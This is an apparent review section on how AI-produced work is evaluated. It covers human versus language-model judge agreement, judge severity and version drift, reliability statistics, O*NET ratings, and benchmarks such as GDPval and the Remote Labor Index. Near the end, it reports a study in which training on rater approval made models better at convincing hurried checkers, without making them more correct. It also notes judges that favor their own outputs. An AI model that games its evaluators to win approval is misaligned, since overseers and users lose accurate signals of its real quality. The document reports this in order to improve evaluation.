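The audit treats the workers' ratings as correct, but the workers may be wrong. A paid participant who skims a legal summary might miss an error that Claude Opus 4.7 catches. If workers often missed such errors, the true share of sound work could be well below 61%, and a stricter judge's estimate could be closer to it.

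The survey collected only one rating per answer, so it can't establish what causes the three-point gap between the workers' average score and a judge's. Shared leniency among the workers would explain the gap, but random mistakes would not.

Language models' verdicts as judges can't all be right, because their acceptance rates range from 3.0% to 97.9%. Automated judges can also be more lenient than people. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the automated grader's scores were 6.4 percentage points higher than people's on average.

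A judge may also be too strict. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research in which language models marked essays down for minor errors that people largely overlooked. Similarly, a judge might correctly notice that a memo lacks a date and reject it, even though a manager would have sent it as it was.

An evaluator could have experts examine answers that workers accepted and a language model judge rejected, along with some on which the workers and the judge agreed, without telling the experts either verdict. If the experts found serious errors in most of the disputed answers, the workers had been too lenient. To find out whether managers would accept the answers anyway, the evaluator would have to show them to managers.

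### Twelve judges and the same essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit examines 12 judges of student writing. Each judge scored every one of 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All but one also scored 1,400 English essays, each rated by two trained people. The essays are fairly short and have official scoring guides, and the judges don't have to decide whether a manager would use them. The effects may therefore be quite different in size for spreadsheets or legal summaries.

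The judges again differed greatly in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama-3.3-70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, depending on the set of essays, while the two trained people differed by about 1%.

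That comparison somewhat overstates how much more the judges vary than the people, because the gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges will usually be larger than the gap between two raters, even if both groups vary equally. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained people's.

When work is graded pass or fail, a strict judge can wrongly fail much of it. If the human scores are taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli then adjusted its scores using 100 essays that people had scored. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. As in Lyu and Thompson's audit, calibration corrected the overall level of the scores much better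 than the individual verdicts.

A single adjustment may also be wrong for part of the score range. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively harsher on good essays than on weak ones. Adding the same number of points to every score would then raise the scores of weak essays too much and those of good essays too little.

### When the model behind a judge changes

A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the scores shifted every time:

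| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter, so an evaluator can't predict the next shift from the last one. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one company's servers, so changes in how the company ran them may have contributed to the shifts.

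An evaluator who changed judges between two surveys could mistake shifts like these for a decline in AI's ability, or miss a real improvement. A drop of 133 points is about 13% of the essay scale. An equivalent drop on the MIT survey's nine-point scale would be about one point, enough to lower the acceptance rate by about ten percentage points.

When a judge model is updated, evaluators can check whether its scoring has shifted by having the old and new versions score the same fixed set of work. In Sunkavalli's study, a simple statistical test on 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smaller, 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Evaluators can't always keep the old version. The provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

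### Repeated scores and separate questions

Asking a judge to score the same essay several times makes the average more stable but doesn't correct a steady bias. If the runs vary independently,

average squared error = bias² + variance between runs / number of runs

In Sunkavalli's data, a judge's scores for the same essay typically varied by about 43 points from run to run. If such a judge is also 100 points too strict, averaging ten runs reduces its typical error only from about 109 points to 101, because the strictness is the same in every run.

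The real judges were already fairly consistent. Reliability here measures how well a judge's scores for the same essay repeat, and nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run. The other three needed two. But even when its scores were averaged over three runs, the best judge came closer to the human scores than a second trained person did on only one of the four English sets.

Asking about each aspect separately did more to reduce halo. Six of the cheaper judges scored five aspects of 125 essays, first in one request and then in a separate request for each aspect. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between aspect scores that remained after adjusting for each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Each request still includes the whole essay, so some halo may remain.

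It is unclear whether automated judges have more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it compared judges' scores on Brazilian essays with people's scores on English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities as the people, no judge had more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli ran this test only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved. The finding about separate requests doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares each judge with itself.

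### Grading professional deliverables

GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, compares an AI deliverable with a professional's, as the experts do. It agrees with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the grader's margin above chance is roughly three quarters of the experts'.

GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. GDPval links this to evidence that language models often favor their own output. The paper also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python programs, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. GDPval recommends human experts as the main graders.

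A panel of judges may reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, uses automated judges in its own version of GDPval. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the results as Elo ratings, relative scores like those used in chess, with one AI model fixed at 1600. Such ratings can rank models, but they don't measure how much of the work is acceptable.

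Criterion-by-criterion grading has produced much higher agreement. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, tests AI agents on 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, maps, scans and other visual material. Its rubrics average 71 criteria per task. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to check things like spreadsheet formulas. On 50 deliverables, its verdicts on individual criteria matched those of experts 96.2% of the time (kappa = 0.91). The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time.

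Agreement is high largely because the rubrics leave little to interpretation. Each criterion states the expected value or feature, so the judge works without the source files. The test also concentrated on the more heavily weighted criteria. It is good evidence that the judge can check work against a detailed rubric, but it doesn't establish whether the rubric covers everything a client would care about. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, earned 73.3% of the weighted points, which doesn't mean that clients would accept 73.3% of its work.

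Singh and colleagues chose a judge from OpenAI so that it wouldn't favor Google's model. They report no sign that the judge favored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came last of the four models. But Astra could have come last even with a judge biased in its favor, if its work was weak enough. Checking the judge's ratings against the experts' verdicts for each model, to see whether its errors favored Astra, would be a better test.

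In other professional fields, how often language model judges agree with people depends on the material. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), people agreed with GPT-5.4 on 93.3% of verdicts about whether an agent had completed parts of healthcare administration tasks, and they agreed with each other at the same rate. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge checking legal answers against a rubric agreed with experts 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. Even with explicit criteria, a judge that works well in one occupation may not work well in another.

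### When judges agree with one another

Several automated judges can agree and all be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a program that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. On every dataset with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. Where Jev made its most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent.

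Combining language model judges helps less than combining independent raters would. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, groups of three judges were still typically 1.3 points stricter than the workers and had a median acceptance rate of 35.3%.

Clearer rubrics don't guarantee better verdicts either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Judges match people more closely when the criterion is fairly objective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective measures.

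### Checks before reporting a judge's acceptance rate

Lyu and Thompson propose a reporting standard for evaluations that average judges' scores, and Zhu proposes one for judges that pass or fail work. The following checks are based on these standards and the two audits.

1. **Acceptance rate.** People and the judge should rate the same answers, and their acceptance rates should match to within a margin set in advance. If the true rate is about 60%, 1,000 independent human ratings give a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to detect a five-point improvement can't rely on a judge that may be ten points off.

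2. **Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.** These can cancel out in the total, so the evaluator should count them separately, using work that experts have checked thoroughly. Statistics that need no known answers can't replace this count. In Zhu's experiment, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for the judge's verdicts and also 0.52 for perfect verdicts. Counting errors by criterion also shows what to fix, since five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

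3. **Simple alternatives.** The judge should predict human verdicts better than a constant rate or a word-frequency program does. If it can't, its scores add little to the human ratings used to calibrate it.

4. **New models and occupations.** Anyone with enough human ratings to calibrate a judge already knows the acceptance rate for that material. The judge is most useful for work that people haven't rated, so the test should include AI models and occupations that played no part in choosing or calibrating it. Lyu and Thompson's test used new tasks and workers, but the models and occupations overlapped with those in the training data.

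5. **Presentation.** Shuffling the order of the answers or rewording the instructions shouldn't change the acceptance rate much. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the scoring guide barely changed which judges were strictest on the Brazilian essays but changed it considerably on the English ones. The evaluator should also check for a preference for long answers. Lyu and Thompson's most accurate judge gave longer answers higher scores even when the workers' ratings were the same.

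6. **Version.** The evaluator should record the exact model, prompt and settings, and regularly have the judge score a fixed set of work again. If the scores shift, the evaluator needs to recalibrate the judge before comparing new acceptance rates with old ones.

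## From single ratings to scores for occupations

An occupation's score is an average of many ratings, in which different workers judged different models' answers to different tasks. If legal work scores lower than accounting, the models may be worse at it, but the survey may also have included a few hard legal tasks or a few strict raters. Evaluators can use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each of these sources contributes to the variation in scores. They can then work out how many tasks and raters they need to average out differences in task difficulty and rater strictness.

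### Dividing up the variation

Suppose several AI models each write a budget memo for several assignments, and every rater scores every memo from 1 to 9. The scores can then vary for seven reasons. The variances here are invented:

| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models write better memos | 0.3 |
| Task | Some assignments are easier for every model | 0.5 |
| Rater | Some raters give higher scores to everything | 0.6 |
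| Model × task | A model is unusually good or bad at one assignment | 0.6 |
| Model × rater | A rater particularly likes one model's style | 0.1 |
| Task × rater | A rater is unusually strict about one assignment | 0.5 |
| Remainder | Anything else, such as a lapse of attention | 1.4 |

Which of these count as error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To rank the models, only differences between them matter. An easy assignment or a lenient rater raises every model's average equally, so it does no harm. The error that remains is

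(model × task) / number of tasks + (model × rater) / number of raters + remainder / (tasks × raters)

With 20 tasks and two raters, the error variance is 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.035, or 0.115. The reliability of the ranking is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.115), or about 0.72.

To report how good each model is, the evaluator must also count variation due to tasks, raters and their interaction as error, which raises the total error to 0.45 and lowers reliability to 0.40. With only two raters, their general strictness or leniency accounts for about two thirds of the error. Tripling the number of raters would raise reliability to 0.62, compared with 0.44 for tripling the number of tasks.

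### Crossed and nested designs

These calculations are possible because the design is crossed, meaning that every rater scores every memo. In a nested design, each rater sees different work. Suppose two paralegals rate two case summaries, and consider two possible situations:

| Situation | Rater 1 on summary A | Rater 1 on summary B | Rater 2 on summary A | Rater 2 on summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
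| Summary B is better | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Rater 2 is more lenient | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

With all four ratings, the evaluator can tell whether the summaries differ in quality or the raters differ in strictness. In a nested design, rater 1 sees only summary A and rater 2 sees only summary B. The evaluator gets a 5 and a 7 in either case, and no later analysis can determine which explanation is right. Giving each summary several raters of its own would average out much of the difference in strictness, but the evaluator still couldn't tell how strict any one rater is.

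The MIT survey is crossed for models, since each worker rated five models' answers to the same assignment, but nested for tasks and occupations, because each worker rated only one assignment.

### What additional raters add

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rating. If r is 0.5, two raters give a reliability of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and four give 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. Eight give only 0.89, because each additional rater removes less error than the one before. The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

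The reliability of occupational ratings depends heavily on the trait being rated. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five experts judged how much each of 21 personality traits helps or harms performance in 125 occupations. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.72 for empathy but 0.21 for dependability. Averaging all five experts' ratings raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.57. Reliability was lower for dependability because the experts thought it beneficial in nearly every job, which left little real variation between occupations to measure, and not because their ratings of it were unusually erratic.

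### Tasks, occupations and job families in the MIT data

Lyu and Thompson estimated the reliability of workers' average ratings in the test portion of the MIT data, which they had set aside for auditing automated judges. They randomly split each occupation's raters into two halves, averaged each half's ratings, and correlated the two sets of averages across occupations. The median correlation over 200 splits was 0.049. Because each average used only half the raters, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full average, and got 0.093. They did the same for tasks and job families.

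| Level | Groups | Ratings per group | Share of variation between groups | Share expected if the groups didn't differ | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 515 | 9 | 22.7% | 22.8% | 0.065 |
| Occupation | 307 | 15 | 14.5% | 13.6% | 0.093 |
| Job family | 22 | 205 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.731 |

In the fourth column, also from Lyu and Thompson, tasks account for 22.7% of the variation in ratings. This does not contradict the last column, because averages of small groups differ by luck, so task averages can differ this much without being reliable. The fifth column shows how much averages would differ if tasks, occupations and job families had no effect, and a quarter of the variation lay between workers' sets of five ratings because some workers are stricter and some assignments harder. The quarter is a guess that fits the task row, so only the other two rows can be used to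 test it. The occupation figure is close to what luck alone would produce, while the job-family figure is three times the luck-only figure.

To find how many ratings a reliable score would need, an analyst can rearrange the Spearman–Brown formula:

k = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

For occupations, r is now the reliability of the existing average, 0.093. Raising it to 0.80 would take 0.8 × 0.907 / (0.093 × 0.2), or about 39 times as many ratings, which is roughly 570 per occupation from about 115 workers. The added ratings would have to come from new workers rating new assignments of the same kind, because more ratings from the same three workers would reflect the same strictness. Tasks would need about 58 times as many ratings to reach 0.80, and job families only about one and a half times as many.

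The estimate of 39 times as many ratings is rough. Lyu and Thompson give an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the correlation between halves, which implies a range from 21 to nearly 200 times as many. The test portion is only about a tenth of the data. The full data has about 67 ratings per occupation instead of 15, which by the same formula would raise the reliability from 0.093 to about 0.32, still too low for a ranking.

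The split also doesn't separate the effects of raters from those of tasks. Each worker rated a single assignment, so dividing an occupation's workers into two groups usually divides its assignments too. The two halves' scores may disagree because one group of workers was stricter or had harder assignments, or because real differences between occupations are small.

Low reliability limits what anyone can learn from occupation scores. Under standard assumptions, even a perfect measure of an occupation's true score would correlate only about 0.30 with the workers' averages in the test portion. The trained Qwen judge's correlation of 0.254 when scoring answers one at a time, although low, may therefore be near the most that any judge could reach. Lyu and Thompson also repeatedly resampled the assignments in each occupation and found that only 102 of the 307 occupations had acceptance rates clearly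 above or below 50%.

Scores for job families are more reliable than scores for single occupations. In the full survey by Mertens and colleagues, the legal family's acceptance rate of 49.8% comes from 600 ratings by about 120 workers. If a quarter of the variation lies between workers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the legal rate is probably below the overall rate of 60%. The high split-half reliability doesn't rule out that legal workers are stricter as a group, because both halves of a random split would share that strictness.

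### Spending a fixed number of ratings

One rating per answer is enough to estimate an average over all the tasks in a survey. Under the same assumption about workers, the 4,501 test ratings give an overall acceptance rate with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The average occupation in the same data has 15 ratings from three workers, and its margin of error is about 35 points.

An evaluator with a limited number of ratings should allocate them according to the claim they are meant to support. Suppose there are 1,200 ratings of one AI model's work, each from a different worker, with one deliverable per task. The variance in ratings is 0.2 between occupations, 1.8 between tasks in the same occupation and 2 from raters' errors, so a single rating of a deliverable has a reliability of 0.5.

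| Design | Margin of error for the overall average score | Reliability of one task's score | Reliability of an occupation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 occupations, 20 tasks each, 1 rater per task | ±0.16 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 60 occupations, 5 tasks each, 4 raters per task | ±0.21 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 12 occupations, 20 tasks each, 5 raters per task | ±0.32 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Spreading the ratings over 1,200 tasks gives the most precise overall average. Each new task also adds a new rater, so it reduces the effects of both chance in task selection and raters' errors. A second rater for the same task reduces only the effect of raters' errors.

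Using four raters per task makes sense if the evaluator wants to know which particular tasks AI does well. A company deciding whether to have AI prepare its monthly expense report needs this kind of evidence. But this design is the worst of the three for ranking occupations, because five tasks are a small sample of the work in a job.

For ranking occupations, it is better to cover fewer of them thoroughly. The third design reaches a reliability of 0.65 with the same budget, but it leaves out 48 occupations and doubles the margin of error for the overall average. If the 20 tasks are all the tasks in the occupation, chance plays no part in which tasks the evaluator drew, and the reliability would be about 0.94.

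An evaluator can also estimate how reliable a broad survey's single ratings are without having every answer rated twice. Having a second worker rate 500 randomly chosen answers would add only about 1% to the number of ratings in the full data. If the reliability of one rating were 0.5, this sample would estimate it with a margin of error of about ±0.07. Before collecting more ratings, the evaluator could then work out how many each task or occupation needs.

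### How O*NET rates hundreds of occupations

The O*NET program has the same problem on a larger scale, because it publishes ratings of skills, activities and traits for hundreds of occupations. It has traditionally collected these ratings from jobholders, occupational experts and trained analysts. For its new ratings of personality traits, which it calls work styles, it used language models and checked their ratings against people's.

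Putka and colleagues began by choosing 125 occupations that matched the full list in job family and required preparation. In a crossed design, five researchers who study personality at work and eight O*NET analysts each rated the same 21 traits for every occupation, on a scale from −3 (very detrimental to performance) to +3 (very beneficial). This produced 34,125 ratings, about three quarters as many as in the full MIT data, for less than a fifth as many occupations. The raters practiced on three occupations and discussed their disagreements, did the same with another 22, and then rated the last 100 on their own.

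Putka and colleagues excluded a single rater's score when it was two or more points from the average of the others. They did this for 16.2% of the experts' combinations of trait and occupation. They calculated the reliabilities after these exclusions, so the published figures are probably somewhat higher than the raw ratings would give. The average reliability was 0.84 for the five experts and 0.78 for the eight analysts, so the quality of the raters mattered more here than their number.

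The language models then rated the same occupations. Putka and colleagues used two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Llama 3.3, ran each three times, and averaged the nine ratings. They estimated reliability with generalizability theory. The runs are nested in the models, since each run belongs to one model, and the formula is in essence

variance between occupations / (variance between occupations + disagreement between models / 3 + variation between runs / 9)

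"Disagreement between models" here means that they order the occupations differently. The average reliability was 0.98, which in theory means that three other models would produce almost the same ratings. However, two of the three models used were versions of the same model, so a more varied group might agree less.

This kind of reliability measures only consistency. The correlation with the experts' ratings is a better test of accuracy, and it averaged 0.84 across the traits for the models and 0.76 for the analysts. The prompts contained examples based on the experts' ratings, and the models' average was 0.80 when the occupations in those examples were excluded. The models' correlation was much lower for some traits, at 0.47 for dependability and 0.51 for humility. The models' original ratings were generally too high, so Putka and colleagues adjusted them to match the experts' average and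 spread.

They then had the models rate all 891 occupations for which O*NET needed data, which produced 18,711 ratings. They flagged 575 of these for close review, for instance because the models disagreed with each other or with the experts. One of the five experts, Fred Oswald, reviewed all the ratings and changed 249 (1.3%), all of them flagged. The low percentage is encouraging, but Oswald started from the models' answers and paid most attention to the flagged ones. He could easily have missed a mistake that all three models made in an occupation the experts had never rated.

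The human ratings remain useful after models start doing the rating. If a provider withdraws one of the models, Putka and colleagues advise having its replacement rate the same 125 occupations, so that O*NET can compare the new ratings with the experts' ratings. This arrangement might work less well for deliverables, because judging whether a care plan is acceptable requires finding the mistakes in a particular document, whereas general knowledge about nursing is enough to judge whether empathy helps a nurse.

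### Weighting tasks and occupations

To combine task scores into an occupation score, an analyst has to decide how much each task counts. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) review 19 studies of AI's effect on work and find several approaches. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Webb weighted tasks by their importance, relevance and frequency. Appel and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, weighted each task by its share of working time.

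These choices can change the result. Here is an invented example for a paralegal:

| Task | Acceptance rate | Importance, 1–5 | Share of time | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching precedent | 40% | 5 | 50% | Core |
| Drafting documents | 70% | 4 | 40% | Core |
| Ordering office supplies | 90% | 2 | 10% | Supplemental |

The occupation's acceptance rate is 67% if all tasks count equally, 62% if core tasks count double, 60% if tasks are weighted by importance and 57% if they are weighted by time. Time weights are useful for estimating how many hours of work AI could take over. Importance weights are better for judging how well AI handles the parts of the job that matter most, which may take up little of the day.

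Weighting occupations by employment makes an average more representative of the workforce but usually less precise, because a few large occupations dominate it. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of occupations:

effective number = 1 / sum of the squared weights

If one of ten occupations employs half of the workers and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number of occupations is 3.6. An unreliable score for the largest occupation would distort the average. An evaluator who plans to weight by employment should therefore collect more ratings in large occupations, instead of collecting the same number in each and reweighting afterwards.

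A weighted average of task scores can't fully describe an occupation if its tasks depend on each other. Suppose a case needs research, a draft and a filing, and AI does each acceptably 80% of the time. The weighted average is 80% whatever the weights, but all three are acceptable in only about 51% of cases if the failures are independent. Putka and colleagues' 2026 review also points out that lists of tasks leave out much of what makes someone good at a job, such as helping colleagues. It recommends that O*NET have several language models rate both whole occupations and their separate tasks, then compare the results. Where they differ widely, the average of the task scores may miss how the tasks fit together, or the models may be worse at judging whole occupations than single tasks. Ratings from people who do the job would help determine which explanation is right.

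## What an acceptable verdict shows about capability

Two evaluations that count work people judged good enough to use seem to disagree about whether AI can do most office tasks or almost none. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, workers accepted just over 70% of the answers that the best mid-2025 language models gave on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. In October 2025, the best AI agent on the *Remote Labor Index* completed 2.5% of its freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. GPT-5 was tested in both evaluations and scored 1.7% on the Index.

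### Freelance projects and a client's standard

The Index has 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, describe one that asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, based on pictures from different angles. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments, which took 30 hours. The mean project time was 28.9 hours and the mean cost was $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

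An AI agent gets the brief and the files, works without asking questions, and hands in finished files. Three raters each compare these with the professional's version and judge the AI's work to be worse (a reasonable client would reject it), as good (the client would accept it), or better. The last two verdicts count as success, and the majority decides. Raters imagine a reasonable client so that their own tastes matter less.

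The researchers first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional. METR reported a similar problem with software in 2025. An AI agent's code often passed a project's automatic tests but wasn't good enough for the maintainers to adopt without changes.

Many of the early failures on the Index were crude. Of the deliverables whose faults the researchers sorted, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some had more than one of these faults. Scores have since risen quickly:

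| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Later agents worked under better conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little useful software. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Better conditions don't seem to explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%.

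Counting projects also gives cheap and expensive ones the same weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those it completed accounted for only 1.2% of the total price.

### Why the survey and the Index differ so much

A difference in models can't explain the gap between 70% and 2.5%, because both studies included GPT-5 and others of its generation. The survey's overall rate of 60% also includes much older models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

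Task length explains little of it. Mertens and colleagues' fitted curve gives an acceptance rate of about 54% for a 28.9-hour task, only six points below the overall rate. On the Index, agents are no less successful on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

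The Index has a stricter standard, since the AI's work must be as good as an experienced freelancer's, not just usable. But even when only superior answers count, the survey's rate is 27%, more than ten times the best score on the Index in 2025.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the kind of work. Results on *GDPval* support this explanation. Experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the same period as GPT-5, to be at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The Index uses the same standard, but it has many tasks in video, architecture, product design and audio, while *GDPval* mostly involves research and writing.

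The two samples also leave out opposite kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues kept tasks that GPT-4 classified as likely to benefit from a text model. The Index left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. Each choice suits its study, but the survey's rate is too high to represent all remote work, and the Index's was probably too low.

Brand and Burnham found a similar spread among benchmarks in February 2026. The top scores were 4% on the Index, 74% on *GDPval*, counting ties, and 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, at about two hours each, so length doesn't explain the order here either. Its designers deliberately made the tasks harder for AI models.

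### Errors that raters don't find

A rater on the Index has about 20 minutes to check an agent's work on a project that took a professional 28.9 hours on average. That is usually enough time to reject bad work, because one serious flaw is sufficient and raters are instructed to stop when they find it. Accepting work takes longer, since the rater has to look everywhere a serious flaw could be, so the time limit becomes more of a problem as agents improve. When the best agent completed six projects, the researchers could recheck every acceptance themselves, but at a score of 41.3% they would have 99 to recheck.

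Some errors are visible only to someone who reads the whole document. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* examines an AI agent that writes long business reports. To save money, the researchers first showed the automated judge only the beginning and end of each long answer, which for the reports was about 6% of the text. The judge found no contradictions in about 90% of the reports. When it read 20 of the reports in full, only one passed. The judge may have counted some trivial contradictions, and a person who skims a report sees more than 6% of it, but the result shows that a report can look consistent to someone who reads only parts of it.

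Other errors can be found only by checking outside sources. Bove describes two reports, both full of fabrications, that Deloitte produced for government clients in Australia and Canada. A law firm also apologized after fake citations written by AI appeared in a bankruptcy filing. The professionals who sent out these documents had presumably considered them acceptable.

Other faults appear only in use, such as a contract clause that fails in its first dispute. The Index excludes work that takes time to evaluate, like improving a website's position in search results. This makes the evaluation practical but leaves out work for which a quick verdict would be least informative.

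Better-looking work can mislead a checker with limited skills, as happened with an automated judge built for the Index. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge to match people's verdicts on four earlier agents. People had accepted 3.3% of those agents' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. According to the Center, this happened because the judge couldn't operate the design software well enough to inspect the files. Human raters who lack time or specialist knowledge could make the same mistake, and more often as AI work becomes more polished.

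The problem can get worse if developers train models on raters' approval. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, such training made language models better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* cites older research on employees, which similarly concluded that rewarding a substitute for good performance distorts behavior. Evaluators should therefore be especially careful with acceptance rates for models trained on the same kind of verdict.

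### Information that someone else has gathered

Each assignment in the survey includes all the information needed to complete it. In an office, an analyst explaining an overspend must first find out which budget is current and who approved the extra trips. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such information may be difficult or expensive for a company that wants to use AI.

*GDPval* and the Index also supply the necessary information and little else. APEX-Agents includes more irrelevant material. In one of its tasks, an agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, and the task folder also contains files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe.

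The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The work requires models to gather context and use tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can apparently earn about two thirds of the points and still fall short of that standard. The tasks come from a single organization, so other employers might get different results.

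How much the missing context matters depends on how people use the AI. A manager who already knows the facts can type them into a 150-word request in a few minutes, so the survey's acceptance rate is a fair guide for that manager. But it is a poor guide to whether AI could replace the analyst who found the facts.

### Failures that cost more than the work saves

An acceptance rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the AI wrote a dull paragraph or recommended something illegal. *GDPval*'s second review of GPT-5's losing deliverables also shows how serious the failures were. Experts called about 27% bad and about 3% catastrophic, and considered the rest acceptable or even better than the professional's.

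GPT-5 lost no more than about 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic losses make up less than 2% of all its deliverables. That could still be too many for some kinds of work. The check covers only deliverables that experts had ranked lower, so it would miss a dangerous mistake that they overlooked in a deliverable that won.

Whether a rare failure matters depends on its cost. Suppose each budget memo that a company accepts from an AI saves $60 of an analyst's time, but a serious mistake that nobody notices costs $6,000. The company loses money if more than 1% of the accepted memos contain such a mistake. In that case, raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 70% doesn't help, because the extra memos also lose money on average.

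Proving that a failure is rare takes a lot of checking. If experts thoroughly check n accepted memos and find no serious mistakes, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

Experts would have to check 300 memos without finding a single serious mistake to show that the rate of such mistakes is below 1%. The data Lyu and Thompson analyzed have about 67 ratings per occupation, roughly 40 of them acceptances. Even if experts checked all 40 and found no serious mistakes, a rate of 7% would still be possible. A survey large enough to estimate acceptance can therefore be much too small to show that the accepted work is safe to use.

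Small failure rates also add up for people who use an AI system often. The business agent in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* failed to deliver an answer to 3.6% of requests, but 10.3% of its users experienced at least one failure. Among conversations with five or more requests, 16.7% included a failure. If failures were independent, a conversation with exactly five requests would have almost exactly that chance of including one. Some of the conversations were longer, so the failures must have clustered to some extent.

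### One good attempt and dependable work

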